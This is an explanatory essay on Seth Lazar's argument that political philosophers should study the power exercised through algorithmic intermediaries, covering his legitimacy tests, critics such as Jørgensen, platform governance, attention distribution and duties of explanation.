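# Seth Lazar's case that philosophers of AI should study power and legitimacy

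## What Lazar asks philosophers to study, and why

Seth Lazar is a political philosopher who works on artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that computing systems such as search engines, social media feeds and chatbots have given some people new ways to govern others, and that philosophers should work out what could justify that power. Since 2025 he has been a professor at Johns Hopkins University's School of Government and Policy in Washington, after more than a decade at the Australian National University. He leads the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, which researches the safety, governance and ethics of AI.

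Lazar worked on the ethics of war before he turned to AI. His CV, published by the MINT Lab, lists an Oxford doctorate on war and the duties people owe to those close to them, and a 2016 book, *Sparing Civilians*. He then spent several years on risk, asking how someone who believes in strict moral duties should act when unsure of an act's consequences. In one paper, he and Chad Lee-Stronach started from the view that one should always save a life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache, and asked what that view requires when the rescue might fail. From 2018 to 2021 he led ANU's Humanising Machine Intelligence project, and most of his publications since then concern AI. According to Johns Hopkins University's profile *Seth Lazar*, his funders include Google and OpenAI, two of the companies whose power he examines.

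Three terms from neighbouring debates help to place his work. Alignment means making an AI system act on intended goals or values. It is hard partly because good behaviour in training may not carry over to long tasks in the outside world. Alignment researchers started a nonprofit, Resolution, in 2026 in the hope of closing this gap. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers work on this too. The editors of the journal *Philosophy of AI*, for example, invited commentaries in a *Call for Papers* on a taxonomy of AI existential risk by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists tend to give extinction special weight because it would end that future. In 2023 Lazar opposed making extinction the first priority for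 AI, though he has since written about catastrophic risks too.

### The case in outline

Lazar's fullest statement of the case is the text of a lecture he gave at Stanford in 2023. In outline, Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, reasons like this:

1. Political philosophers have the task of helping people decide how to live together. They analyse social relations, diagnose what is wrong with them and propose ideals. Lazar takes from John Rawls, the American theorist of justice, the point that nobody can choose principles of justice for a society without understanding how that society works.
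2. Computing has changed how people associate at least as much as steam and electricity did. The American philosopher John Dewey argued in the 1920s that steam and electricity had done more to change the conditions of social life than everything before them, and he called for a revision of political philosophy to match.
3. Political philosophers, at least those in the analytic tradition, have barely revised their picture of society in response to computing.
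4. When a technology gives some people new power over others, or makes existing power more intense, that power needs a justification.
5. So political philosophers should study the power that people exercise through computing, and ask whether and how they could exercise it properly.

Lazar defines power over someone as the ability to shape that person's prospects, options, beliefs or desires. He is most interested in algorithmic intermediaries, which are computational systems through which people communicate or deal with one another, and which actively shape those dealings. A social media feed is an example because its designers have built it to pick whose words reach whom and to keep adjusting the choice, whereas a telephone line passes on whatever the callers say. Lazar uses "the Algorithmic City" as shorthand for the whole network of social relations that run through such systems. He insists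 that it is not a separate online place, since the people in it are physical and the systems run on cables and servers.

Lazar's subject is broader than "Big Tech". Some of the systems come from small firms that sell software for managing workers, and others come from finance. His example is Aladdin, the investment platform of the asset manager BlackRock. Tens of trillions of dollars pass through it, but a critic of social media companies would overlook it. He also avoids tying his analysis to particular companies because their fortunes changed a good deal even while he was writing, and he wants the analysis to last.

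The comparison with Dewey is prominent in the lecture, but Lazar's argument depends on it less than one might expect. He points to changes in politics, markets, culture and friendship, and to how quickly a company can now put a new system in front of billions of people, rather than measuring computing against electricity. He claims only that the usual means of governing people have shifted, which is weaker than the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's claim that computing makes entirely new kinds of power possible. Even if computing turned out to matter half as much as electricity, the demand for justification would still stand, because it depends only on there being power that is new or newly intense.

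His claim that the discipline has neglected all this is easier to dispute, since Lazar himself lists exceptions, among them books by Jamie Susskind, Mark Coeckelbergh and Mathias Risse, and a 2022 special issue of the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* that he edited with Kate Vredenburgh and Annette Zimmermann. But these specialist works don't refute his complaint, which is about the model of social relations that other political philosophers take for granted. The kind of revision he wants has precedent, as he notes that philosophers have given increasing attention to sex, gender, race, nationality and climate over recent decades.

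### Why good aims are not enough

AI ethics already exists as a field and has produced many lists of principles, so a reader who accepts all five steps might still wonder why the job needs political philosophers. Lazar answered in "Power and AI", a 2022 chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which he later revised as *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024). In the revised version, he complains that people who promote such principles "sometimes imply" that the principles' only function is to make sure AI serves socially acceptable goals. That leaves out who gets power from AI and how they use it. Lazar hedges this criticism, and a code that also gave people explanations and a right of appeal would partly meet it.

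Lazar puts the natural objection to himself. If AI affects people's interests, choices and beliefs, why not judge those effects directly? One could ask whether they leave the worst-off group as well off as possible, or add up benefits and costs, and never mention power. His reply is that one person's power over another is open to objection before anyone asks what it is for:

- **Freedom.** Power can interfere with people's choices, or leave them exposed to interference at someone else's whim.
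- **Equality.** If A has power over B and B has none over A, the two do not stand as equals, however kindly A behaves.
- **Collective self-determination.** A community should shape the shared terms of its own life, and it does not do so when a few executives set those terms.

Of these, the objection from equality is the most important to Lazar's argument. He concedes that AI often makes people freer by giving them new abilities and options, so power and freedom are not simply opposites. He sees a deeper tension between power and equality, because when only one side has power over the other, the relationship remains unequal even if that side treats the other well.

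Lazar's example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people relied on online platforms for public health information. The companies seemed broadly to want to send them to reliable sources, but staff still had to make contested choices about what to show, leave out and put first. Lazar thinks Twitter's sale in 2022 showed how easily a platform's aims can change with its owner. Someone who looked only at the companies' aims would have had no complaint until the sale, even though users had depended on the owners' goodwill all along.

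These objections are presumptive. Lazar allows that enough good might override them, but he thinks that only power used for the right ends, in the right way and by the right people can fully resolve them. He therefore needs to show that a person whom others govern well, but who has no say in how they govern, still has a complaint even when the benefits are large enough to override it. A philosopher who thinks that only outcomes matter will reply that such large benefits leave nobody with a complaint. Lazar bases the complaint on the value of people living together as equals, which will not persuade a reader who gives this kind of equality no weight of its own.

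Lazar brings the same criticism to alignment. OpenAI and other developers describe their safety work as aligning models with human values. Lazar agrees that this is partly true, but says the developers are also using the models to govern users. When a model refuses to draw a celebrity's face, the company is enforcing its terms of service, automatically and with no appeal, on everyone who uses the model. Even if the rule is a good one, it remains open who was entitled to make it and how a user could challenge it. In an interview with the AI company Imbue, he also worried that developers who think only about alignment will build assistants "aligned to the user's interest, and damn everybody else".

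### Single dealings and social structures

Claire Benn and Lazar had made a related criticism of AI ethics in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022). Automated influence is their term for using AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target those people with advertisements, recommendations or posts meant to change their behaviour. Critics commonly object that this invades privacy, exploits users and manipulates them, usually with a single user and a single company in mind. Benn and Lazar argue that each objection is stronger against the social structure that millions of such dealings together form.

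Benn and Lazar use the example of privacy to challenge companies' defence that users agreed to the use of their data. They imagine a user who can use a service and share plenty of data, use it and share only the unavoidable minimum, or stay away. A company does not need everybody's data to train a model that predicts sensitive facts about people. If one user in five is enough, then once that many have chosen to share, the company can infer much the same about a cautious user as about a careless one, so sharing the minimum gives the cautious user little protection. The only real alternative is to stay away, which is not reasonable for someone whose work and friendships depend on the internet. On the usual view of consent, agreement without a reasonable alternative does little to justify the company's use of the data.

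The argument is weaker where a model needs far more data than that, or where people can easily leave a service. But where its assumptions hold, clearer consent forms will not help, because the problem comes from what other people have agreed to. Benn and Lazar conclude that communities have to decide together how companies may use such data.

They reason similarly about exploitation and manipulation. One person's data is worth almost nothing, yet the data of millions has given a few companies great wealth, knowledge and power. A targeted advertisement rarely changes a given person's mind, but a shift of a fraction of a percentage point across a population can decide a close vote.

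This way of arguing has a drawback, which the two authors acknowledge. People who dislike how power is distributed in a society have to agree on what they want instead, whereas a person whose rights a company violates can demand redress without first persuading anyone else. The obvious remedies can also make matters worse, since a large platform gains power by policing everyone else's use of data. The abstract in the MINT Lab's list of publications therefore identifies a "crisis of legitimacy" as the core problem with automated influence.

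### The lectures, the article and the book

Lazar gave the argument its present form in his Tanner Lectures on human values, delivered at Stanford on 24 and 25 January 2023. The first lecture was "Governing the Algorithmic City", with the sociologist Marion Fourcade as discussant. The second was "Communicative Justice and the Political Philosophy of Attention", with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as discussant. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Renée Jorgensen led a seminar on both lectures the next day, according to Stanford University's programme.

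Two years later, on 27 January 2025, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City*, a 67-page article with the same title as the first lecture.

The book has taken longer. Lazar first announced it as *Connected by Code: How AI Structures, and Governs, the Ways we Relate*, but has since renamed it *The Algorithmic City: Power, Justice, and AI*, according to the MINT Lab's notice *The Algorithmic City*. Oxford University Press is to publish it, and it will contain the two lectures, commentaries by the four discussants and Lazar's reply. Johns Hopkins gives the publication year as 2026, but the Norwegian library supplier Bibliotekenes lists a 288-page volume, free to read online, for 11 February 2027. The book was therefore probably still unpublished in early December 2026. Until it comes out, the argument is available in the article and the draft of the first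 lecture.

### Why so few philosophers take part

In October 2026 Lazar again complained that philosophers "aren't as involved in the conversation as they should be". Justin Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, printed his remarks in *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (Weinberg, 2026). One reason, Lazar wrote, is that the philosophy of AI and computing has often been marginal within the discipline, apart from some work in logic and the philosophy of mind. He attributes this to the isolation of many who took up the subject without a community around them. In the Stanford lecture he had blamed an outdated picture of society rather than working conditions. Money and institutions can change working conditions more easily than they can change a discipline's assumptions.

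Some of that change has begun, though not always around the questions Lazar cares about most. Eight days earlier, *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, 2026) reported that Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, gave the London School of Economics $5.3 million for a Global Priorities Research Group. The group's members will ask which problems matter most and concentrate on the largest-scale challenges that transformative AI may bring.

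Lazar's remedy is *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, an annual volume with a conference in Washington. He is its executive editor, and Jeffrey Howard of University College London and Rachel Sterken of the University of Hong Kong are associate editors. The Cosmos Institute is running an accompanying manuscript competition with a $10,000 prize. The editors encourage contributors to post drafts publicly so that people outside philosophy can read them. Lazar considers the conference especially important because AI systems can now "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper", and he thinks philosophical progress takes more than accumulating true claims.

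## How to identify algorithmic power and test whether it is justified

Lazar's first Stanford lecture contains a method that a researcher can apply to many online systems. The researcher works out who gains power through the system, what kind of power it is, whether anybody should have it at all, and what would justify it. Lazar doesn't number these steps, and the last step takes up most of the lecture.

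### Finding the power

The method applies to algorithmic intermediaries, which many AI systems are not. For example, a judge may consult a machine-learning model before granting bail, but the judge and the defendant don't interact through the model. The judge's power still needs a justification, but Lazar's account of intermediaries doesn't provide one.

In a system that connects people, such as an online marketplace, there are three kinds of power to look for. First, the people who run the marketplace have power over its users. They can make a business succeed or fail by changing how the search ranks sellers, and they can cut sellers off from customers by banning them. Second, some users gain power over others. Lazar points out that when people are misled online, somebody usually wrote the misleading post, and the system gave its writer an audience and an incentive, though critics often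 blame "the algorithm". Third, the designers have power over society as a whole through these relationships. As more people trade, date and argue online, markets, courtship and politics change, often in ways that no designer intended. The United Nations' 2025 Human Development Report uses the same three headings, according to MINT Lab's *UN Human Development Report Highlights Seth Lazar’s Work on Algorithmic Power*.

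The researcher also needs to know how much power there is. In his chapter on automatic authorities, Lazar measures its degree (how much difference the holder can make to someone's life), its scope (how many of that person's choices it reaches) and its concentration (how few people hold it over how many). Automation can raise the degree without making the penalty harsher. A lender whose software disables a car after one missed payment has more power than a lender who must send debt collectors, because the borrower can no longer hope to miss a payment without being penalized.

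### What kind of power it is

Extrinsic power, such as law, sets limits from outside a relationship. People deal with one another directly within those limits, and they can break the law and risk the penalty. Intermediary power works from inside the relationship. Lazar compares extrinsic power to a river's banks and intermediary power to the bonds between the water molecules. In Meta's virtual world Horizon Worlds, for instance, the designers put a four-foot boundary around each avatar so that no one could get close enough to grope another, rather than banning groping and punishing offenders.

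People have always held intermediary power. Shakespeare's Iago, who comes between Othello and his wife, adapts his methods to each person but can ruin only a few lives. Lazar calls this agential power, because an agent can adjust it at will. Language and marriage law also shape relationships from the inside, across a whole society, but no single person can rewrite them. Lazar calls this structural power. The owners of large algorithmic intermediaries have both kinds of power. When Mark Zuckerberg decided that polarising political posts should spread less on Facebook, he could change the news feeds of a vast population without waiting for anyone to cooperate.

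Critics of a feed can say who should change it, because they can name a company, an executive and a decision behind it. Philosophers who object to structural power in capitalist societies have trouble doing this, since that power comes from millions of people acting without coordination. Lazar adds that owners' control is imperfect, and that they can't make society do whatever they want.

Renée Jørgensen, a philosopher who discussed the lectures at Stanford, thinks Lazar should have started with the governed instead of the powerful. In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (2023), she asks what options people need to avoid oppression. Feminist philosophers such as Susan Okin and Iris Marion Young examined families and markets in this way and found injustices that no ruler had imposed. A researcher who looks only for a powerful party will miss such injustices. But her question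 doesn't replace Lazar's, because when there is an identifiable owner, people still need to know what would entitle that owner to govern.

Jørgensen also finds a gap in Lazar's categories. Lazar mostly pairs extrinsic power with threats, and intermediary power with pre-emptive governance, which controls behaviour through the options people have. But a park bench with armrests that stop anyone lying down is both extrinsic and pre-emptive. It is therefore safer to record separately where the power operates and whether people could disobey.

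### Why not abolish it?

Since power over others is open to objection, one might want to get rid of it. Lazar accepts this for some of it, and writes that the power and fortunes of some leading figures in technology have no place in a just society. He gives three reasons against abolishing algorithmic power altogether:

1. People gain too much from algorithmic intermediaries to give them up, and the harms are not sufficient grounds for outlawing them. Whoever runs them will have power over the users.
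2. Somebody has to govern how users treat each other. Legislators can set some of the rules, but the companies must often carry them out.
3. Social structures are usually very hard to change on purpose, and these systems offer a rare chance to reform them. So far their owners have reshaped society mostly as a side effect of seeking profit.

The second reason is the strongest, because bullies and fraudsters would keep their power over users even if a platform's staff lost all of theirs. The first shows that the power will persist but doesn't show that its present holders should have it. The third is also a reason to worry about that power, since an owner who could easily reform a society through its feeds could damage it just as easily. Lazar himself asks for humility and caution here.

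### The what, how and who tests

The remaining power has to pass three tests. The "what" test requires it to serve good enough ends, the "how" test requires limits that others can check and enforce, and the "who" test requires whoever holds the power to have a right to it. Lazar derives these tests from liberty, relational equality and collective self-determination, the same values he uses to object to power. By liberty he means negative liberty, or protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. He rejects the stricter republican ideal, on which even the possibility of arbitrary interference makes a person unfree, because he thinks nobody could remove that possibility and trying to would be undesirable.

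Suppose Alice governs Bob, Carol and Dan, and governs them well. She passes the what test, and Bob suffers no wrongful interference today. But if nothing makes her govern well tomorrow, he is still at risk, so his liberty is incomplete. The case for the how test is that procedural limits reduce this risk, bring Bob closer to being Alice's equal by giving him some power over her, and let the group hold her to account. Even with these limits, if Alice appointed herself, she still ranks above the others, and she rather than the group sets the terms of their shared life. Lazar concludes that her authority has to come from the people she governs, through democratic procedures.

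Large enough benefits can override an objection to power without resolving it. Lazar thinks this is sometimes the best anyone can do, as when a government takes emergency powers against a grave and urgent threat. Outside emergencies, he asks for more than large benefits. If Alice could accept limits and seek authorisation without an unreasonable burden, it doesn't matter that the good she does outweighs Bob's objection, because she could have avoided giving him one. The argument is sound but incomplete, because it depends heavily on what counts as a reasonable burden, and a consequentialist will want to settle that by cost-benefit analysis too.

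Lazar varies the strictness of these tests with the stakes and with what the power is for. This is his response to the objection that the tests may be too strict for platforms, which can't imprison anyone. A company governs when it blocks an upload to protect copyright, because it is enforcing a norm. The how and who tests are less demanding when it shows a targeted advertisement, which only influences people. Lazar grants that losing a Google account is nothing like conscription, but platforms also shape friendships and romances that liberal states mostly leave alone, and a handful of executives make the main decisions.

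The three values can also conflict. In *Algorithms and the justification of power*, an account of an earlier seminar by Lazar in Toronto, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes worries that ordinary people use platforms to force others to conform. A community could democratically authorise censorship and still wrong the people it silences. The "what" test should identify this wrong, but Lazar's lecture contains no general rule for ranking liberty against collective self-determination.

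### The Oversight Board and the problem of authorisation

The Oversight Board reviews decisions by Facebook (now Meta) about what users may post. Lazar uses it as an example of power that may pass two tests and fail the third. He thinks its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But Facebook created the Board, and users never authorised it to govern them.

Recent cases fit this description if one tests the Board and Meta separately. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician because it found that the video contained hate speech against refugees. Meta's own procedures look weaker. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reported that the Board saw "serious questions" about due process in the way Meta deactivates accounts. In October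 2026 the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and of an Instagram account for "No Kings", a protest movement against Donald Trump. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reported that Meta blamed technical glitches for removing content. The Board plainly can criticise the company that created it, which helps with the how test but gives users no say in who sits on the Board or what powers it has.

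Staying on a platform does not seem to be enough to authorise it because, as with data sharing, most people have no reasonable way to stay away. MacInnes reports Lazar's further point that someone who leaves Twitter must still live with any polarisation it causes. In the lecture, Lazar adds that a choice between two badly run platforms gives authority to neither, so the alternative would have to pass the three tests itself. Even then, it would be odd if a bad platform gained authority because a good one existed, since its owners would benefit from good governance that their rival paid for. A take-it-or-leave-it offer is also hardly how equals settle the terms of a shared life.

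Lazar favours regulating platforms, but doubts that a democratic state can authorise their power by doing so. American legislators, for example, can't speak for a platform's users in Brazil. Even when all the users live in one democracy, he doesn't want the state to license private rulers over them. He cites Elizabeth Anderson's similar view that employers' power over staff remains objectionable even though employment law permits it. State ownership isn't an obvious solution either. MacInnes notes that many governments outside the West take a more direct part in creating and supervising digital public spaces, which Lazar had left aside by emphasising private companies.

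It is therefore unclear how a transnational platform could pass the who test, because Lazar doesn't describe an electorate for one or a procedure by which that electorate could decide. Others have found the same difficulty. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) includes a democratic mandate and a human official who answers for the consequences among the requirements of legitimate authority, and lists both among the things platforms lack. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a company can improve its procedures and still have no credible link to an identifiable political community. Its remedies are binding public law, rules that companies and regulators write together, and channels through which the people affected can contest them. These are more practical than a worldwide vote, but they substitute for authorisation by the users, and Lazar would have to decide how good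 a substitute he could accept.

### Pre-Emptopolis

Philosophers have mostly discussed authority in terms of commands and threats. John Rawls set out when a state may coerce its citizens, and A. John Simmons asked whether citizens have a duty to obey the law. Lazar tests this approach with an imaginary online society called Pre-Emptopolis, where most inhabitants spend most of their time. Any attempt to hit someone or steal virtual property fails. Language models read every message and block any that would break the designers' norms, so nobody can disobey.

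The inhabitants of Pre-Emptopolis could ask what entitles its designers to decide which actions are possible. That would not be a question about authority if authority were only a right to coerce or to be obeyed. Lazar infers that authority is fundamentally a right to govern, of which the right to coerce is one form. People have a corresponding duty not to resist or interfere with those who govern, though they remain free to resist a particular rule. Defenders of the older theories could stretch "coercion" to cover the removal of options, but they would then need the justification Lazar asks for, one that covers much more than threats.

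The argument also applies to existing states, since they too build barriers and decide which legal relationships are available. It does not depend on anyone building Pre-Emptopolis, which Lazar thinks existing technology is unlikely to allow, partly because no software is perfectly secure.

Joseph Raz's theory of authority is harder to dismiss than a simple duty to obey. For Raz, a law has authority over people when following it helps them do what they have most reason to do better than their own judgement would. A defender of Pre-Emptopolis could say that its designers help people in the same way, only more reliably. But Raz was explaining why people should follow directives, and Pre-Emptopolis has none. Lazar wants more than good guidance mainly because he values equality. When people disagree about right and wrong, someone who settles the matter for everyone, unasked, treats the others'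 judgement as worth less, even if the answer is correct. Raz did allow that in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, so the two views may differ less in practice than in principle.

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword had already imagined a society that technology alone keeps in order, and concluded that legal authority would be redundant there. Lazar agrees about legal authority, but thinks Brownsword wrongly treats law as the basic case. On Brownsword's account, a body governs in keeping with the rule of law if the law of the land licenses it to govern. That standard is much easier to apply than Lazar's, so a researcher might reasonably check it first. But it can't show whether the law was right to grant the licence, or which country's law counts when the users live in many countries.

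### What law supplies by accident

To apply the how test, a researcher needs standards that suit code as well as law. Lazar looks beneath familiar legal procedures and finds five values:

- **Authorship:** people know the rules in advance and have a chance to influence them.
- **Transparency:** they can find out how the rules apply and who applies them.
- **Consistency:** those in charge treat similar cases alike.
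- **Accountability:** people can challenge decisions, and officials answer for misconduct.
- **Resistibility:** people can push back when the official channels fail.

Transparency has to extend beyond the person a decision affects. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to establish that those who govern them do so legitimately and with authority. He also wants power to be resistible, so that people have the means to resist if someone captures the institutions. This is compatible with a duty not to resist a rightful ruler. When people could resist with little risk or hardship and choose not to, their choice is also some evidence that they accept the government.

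Lazar calls publicity and resistibility accidental virtues of law, and compares them to the fairness of insurance. When nobody can predict who will fall ill, the lucky have to subsidise the unlucky, so insurance is fair without anyone intending it. If genetic prediction became good enough, insurers could cover only the lucky, and fairness would take deliberate effort. Similarly, a government that relies on people to comply has to tell them the law. People can then criticise the law, and because the government relies on their compliance, they can also protest by openly breaking it. A platform's designers don't have to publicise their rules or rely on users' willingness to follow them. They can hide a rule, set different rules for different users, or enforce a rule so thoroughly that users can't disobey it. Users will therefore have these protections only if someone deliberately builds them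 in.

Jørgensen objects that this contrast makes the law look less controlling than it is. Some options, such as marrying, standing for office or holding credit, exist only because a society recognises them. Officials can withhold these as completely as a programmer can, without needing publicity or obedience. Her examples include American women, who could not get credit in their own names until 1974, and same-sex parents in Padua, where the authorities removed non-biological mothers from their children's birth certificates. Generic options, like speaking, are difficult to control anywhere. Protesters in China held up blank sheets of paper, and their supporters online got past the censors by posting the word "good" repeatedly.

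Jørgensen is right that publicity and resistibility belong to rules that need people's compliance, not to law as such. Lazar notes that law creates options like marriage, but he gives this too little weight. Researchers should therefore look at the kind of option more than at whether an official or a programmer controls it. Some differences remain. She accepts that automated censorship leaves fewer officials who might decline to enforce a rule, and that people may object less to a blocked post than to a prison sentence.

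### Whether a platform can be neutral

The "what" test requires power to serve good ends, and people disagree about which ends are good. Many liberal philosophers want governments to justify their rules by reasons that people with different ways of life can share, even if the rules affect those people unequally. Lazar supports this ideal of justificatory neutrality but thinks it is harder to achieve on a platform than under law.

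One reason is that the designers of a feed have more decisions to make than a legislature, which can rule out the worst speech and leave the rest alone. The designers must also rank what remains. Another is that an online action is usually possible only because someone enabled it. Lazar argues that designers who knowingly keep an option available contribute to what users do with it, and to some extent endorse it. He admits that this argument depends on a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, which consequentialists reject. His third reason is that when platforms take a hands-off approach, the result in practice is "a toxic mess".

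Jørgensen disputes the second reason. Twitter's designers enabled people to post text, but nobody could sensibly take them to endorse every sentence users wrote. She also denies that governments can set fair starting conditions and stand back, because they have to decide who counts as a legal person or a parent, and every pavement and underpass suits some people better than others. If she is right, the problem Lazar identifies applies to governing in general. His point about the number of decisions still holds. It shows only a difference of degree, but that is enough to support his claim that neutrality is harder online.

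Lazar and Jørgensen end up wanting similar things. Lazar would aim for liberal pluralism even where neutrality is out of reach. Jørgensen borrows from the philosopher Quill Kukla a right to the city, which includes being able to change shared spaces as well as use them. Online, it would mean that users have appropriate influence over choosing and revising the rules. A researcher can look for this more concretely than for authorisation in the abstract, for example by checking whether users have ever managed to change a rule.

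## The test applied to online attention, automated decisions and language models

### Online attention

Lazar's second Stanford lecture applies the what, how and who tests to public speech online. In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, Lazar (2024) divides communication into two parts, in which one person expresses something and another attends to it. Posting takes almost no effort, so attention is the scarce part, and platforms strongly influence where it goes.

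Platforms govern speech through their architecture, moderation and curation. Architecture covers what people can do, such as post anonymously, edit a post or choose who sees it. Moderation means enforcing the platform's rules against people who seem to have broken them. Curation means choosing which posts to show to whom. A recommender system filters the available posts down to a shortlist for each user, then ranks it. Lazar therefore measures amplification on a scale from zero, for a post on nobody's shortlist, to one, for a post at the top of everybody's, so he doesn't have to guess how far the post would have spread without the platform.

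Platforms moderate when they hide a post for breaking a rule, and curate when they hide it for being dull. Critics write mostly about moderation, but Lazar thinks it is the smaller part of platforms' power, because few posts are ever considered for removal, while a platform's architecture and ranking affect every post.

Lazar blames platforms' design for some of the abuse, misinformation and manipulation online, but admits that researchers dispute the causes. He also accepts that the evidence generally doesn't support the popular idea that people live in online echo chambers. He argues that even if users are mostly at fault, changing the design is a more promising remedy than asking them to be nicer. That is plausible, but it needs separate evidence about which changes work, which Lazar leaves to experiment.

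Philosophers usually approach such questions through freedom of expression. Lazar supports a strong right to it but thinks it gives platforms too little guidance. He imagines an authority that has to choose a community's language and can update it for everyone at any time. Telling this authority not to interfere would be useless, because any language it chose would make some things easier to say than others. Similarly, two platforms could restrict speech equally and still give speakers very different audiences. Platforms therefore need a theory of communicative justice, meaning an account of how to promote people's interests in communicating while respecting them as moral equals.

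People communicate to be acknowledged and taken seriously, to learn, to act together, to find a community and to be entertained. Lazar adds a collective interest that he calls civic robustness: people's ability to form an effective public in response to whoever governs them. This is different from democracy. His university at the time was not democratic, and he thinks perhaps it should not have been, but its staff and students still needed to be able to criticise its managers together. To do that, people need accurate information, private channels, attention to the same problem, and enough trust to accept a decision that goes against them. The political theorists Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung also want people to argue in terms of the common good. Lazar doesn't ask for this, partly because privileged people find it easier to do.

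If a company's executives design a feed around what they think is good for people, they put themselves above the users. If they give users whatever holds their attention, they repeat an approach that has already failed and rely on preferences the platform has partly shaped. They could instead show the newest posts first, which involves no judgement of anyone's merits. Lazar grants that this is more egalitarian in one way, but it leaves users to do the sorting and makes it harder for people with a common problem to notice each other. He would rather have platforms promote interests that people share whatever their politics. A defender of chronological feeds could reply, with more support from Lazar's own theory than he allows, that owners who fail the who test shouldn't choose what the public notices, however good their aims.

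Lazar borrows from John Rawls to explain how platforms should distribute attention. Speakers should have a fair opportunity to reach an audience, just as applicants should for a job, so talent and effort may affect their chances but race may not. Platforms should also serve readers' interests as well as possible, giving extra weight to groups that society already disadvantages. Lazar doesn't rank speakers above readers, so a platform may have to trade off their interests.

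### A worked example: 1,000 views

In an invented case, a town plans to close a bus route, and ten residents post about it. The platform has 1,000 views to share among them. One resident is a well-known commentator who writes angry posts, and another is a nurse who has worked out which patients could no longer reach the clinic. Rule A ranks posts by the clicks and replies they will probably attract. Rule B gives each resident 50 views and divides the other 500 according to how informative a varied panel of readers finds each post.

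| Speaker | Views under Rule A | Views under Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Commentator | 640 | 80 |
| Nurse | 40 | 200 |
| Each of the other eight | 40 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Rule B does better on the "what" test, because readers learn more about the closure and every speaker has some chance of a hearing. A fair opportunity doesn't require equal views, so the nurse's larger share is not a problem, and the commentator's 640 views don't by themselves show that Rule A is unfair. There is more reason to suspect unfairness if those views come from a following that the platform built by recommending the commentator for years. A drawback of Rule B is that if one of the ten speakers is spreading a false rumour, the rumour gets at least 50 views.

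Either rule could do better on the how test. For example, the platform might publish Rule A and let outsiders audit it, but keep the membership of Rule B's panel secret. If the company's executives simply picked the rule, neither one passes the who test, and the executives could switch between the two at any time.

### Harms without a culprit, and who should govern

Some harms come from many posts, none of which deserves a penalty. Lazar illustrates this with a man trapped in a tank and 1,000 people who each have a button. In one version, each press has a one in 1,000 chance of flooding the tank. If everyone presses, the man has about a 63% chance of drowning, though almost every press does nothing. In the other, each press adds a litre of water, and the man drowns once the tank holds more than 700 litres. If all 1,000 people press, he drowns, but he would have drowned without any one of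 those presses.

Online, thousands of posts may each have a tiny chance of radicalising someone, or thousands of people may "like" a cruel remark. Banning all of them would be disproportionate. Lazar would instead have the platform show such posts to fewer people, because the platform combines harmless contributions into a harmful whole, as the tank does. This would also let a company make individually innocent posts hard to find, so the how test is especially important here.

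Someone who loses an account should be able to appeal. But appealing the ranking of one post achieves little, so Lazar wants outsiders to check for patterns, such as whether moderators respond more readily to complaints from one group than another. These outsiders would need access to the platform's data and algorithms, and the company would have to disclose which alternative designs it could have chosen.

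On the who test, Lazar is more constructive than in the first lecture. He proposes that democratic governments give platforms a broad mandate, somewhat as the European Union's Digital Services Act does, but stay out of daily decisions, because he considers states the biggest threat to communicative justice. The platforms could be public bodies as independent as the BBC, or private companies that no longer profit from surveillance and engagement. Until then, he thinks a company that aims at communicative justice can have temporary authority because it is competent and nobody better is available. This is a large concession, since he denies that governing well gives anyone the right to govern. The mandate also does not solve the problem of borders, since, as Lazar notes, European rules change what platforms do worldwide.

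### Automated decisions

Outsiders can't check a system that nobody will explain to them. In his paper on democratic duties of explanation, Lazar asks to whom the powerful owe explanations, and why. Some computational systems are secret, some have too many parts for one person to follow, and some rely on machine-learning models whose patterns people can't interpret. Secrecy may be a bigger part of the problem than it seems. Arvind Narayanan, the discussant for the second lecture, complains that people often treat recommendation algorithms as black boxes when specialists know a lot about how they work. He makes this point in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

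Lazar's argument runs as follows:

1. People who govern others have to pass the how and who tests.
2. Nobody can enforce limits without being able to tell when officials break them. And people who can't tell whether those in power treat them as equals do not stand as equals.
3. Authorising someone is like consenting to something: it doesn't work if it is uninformed or secret. Suppose a town appoints 100 litter constables by a secret lottery and keeps no record. If one of them orders you to pick up somebody else's litter, you have no reason to obey, because no one can show that the constable has any authority.
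4. So citizens must be able to check whether those who govern them pass both tests, and they can do this only if those who govern can explain their decisions.

Officials therefore owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. Suppose a benefits office correctly rejects a claim through a process that nobody authorised. The claimant may have no valid complaint about the result, but other citizens still have a valid complaint about the process, because they have a right to decide who governs and how. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, instead defends an individual right, based on people's need to look after their own interests when institutions make decisions about them. Lazar regards the two accounts as complementary.

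Lazar requires officials to be able to explain a system when asked, but not to explain every decision to everyone. They can sometimes explain it in private to elected representatives, for example when publishing a search algorithm would help people cheat it, or when an army uses AI against an enemy. They have to show which rules and evidence the system uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether a small change in the data would reverse its decisions, and who is responsible for it. They don't have to describe a model's inner workings.

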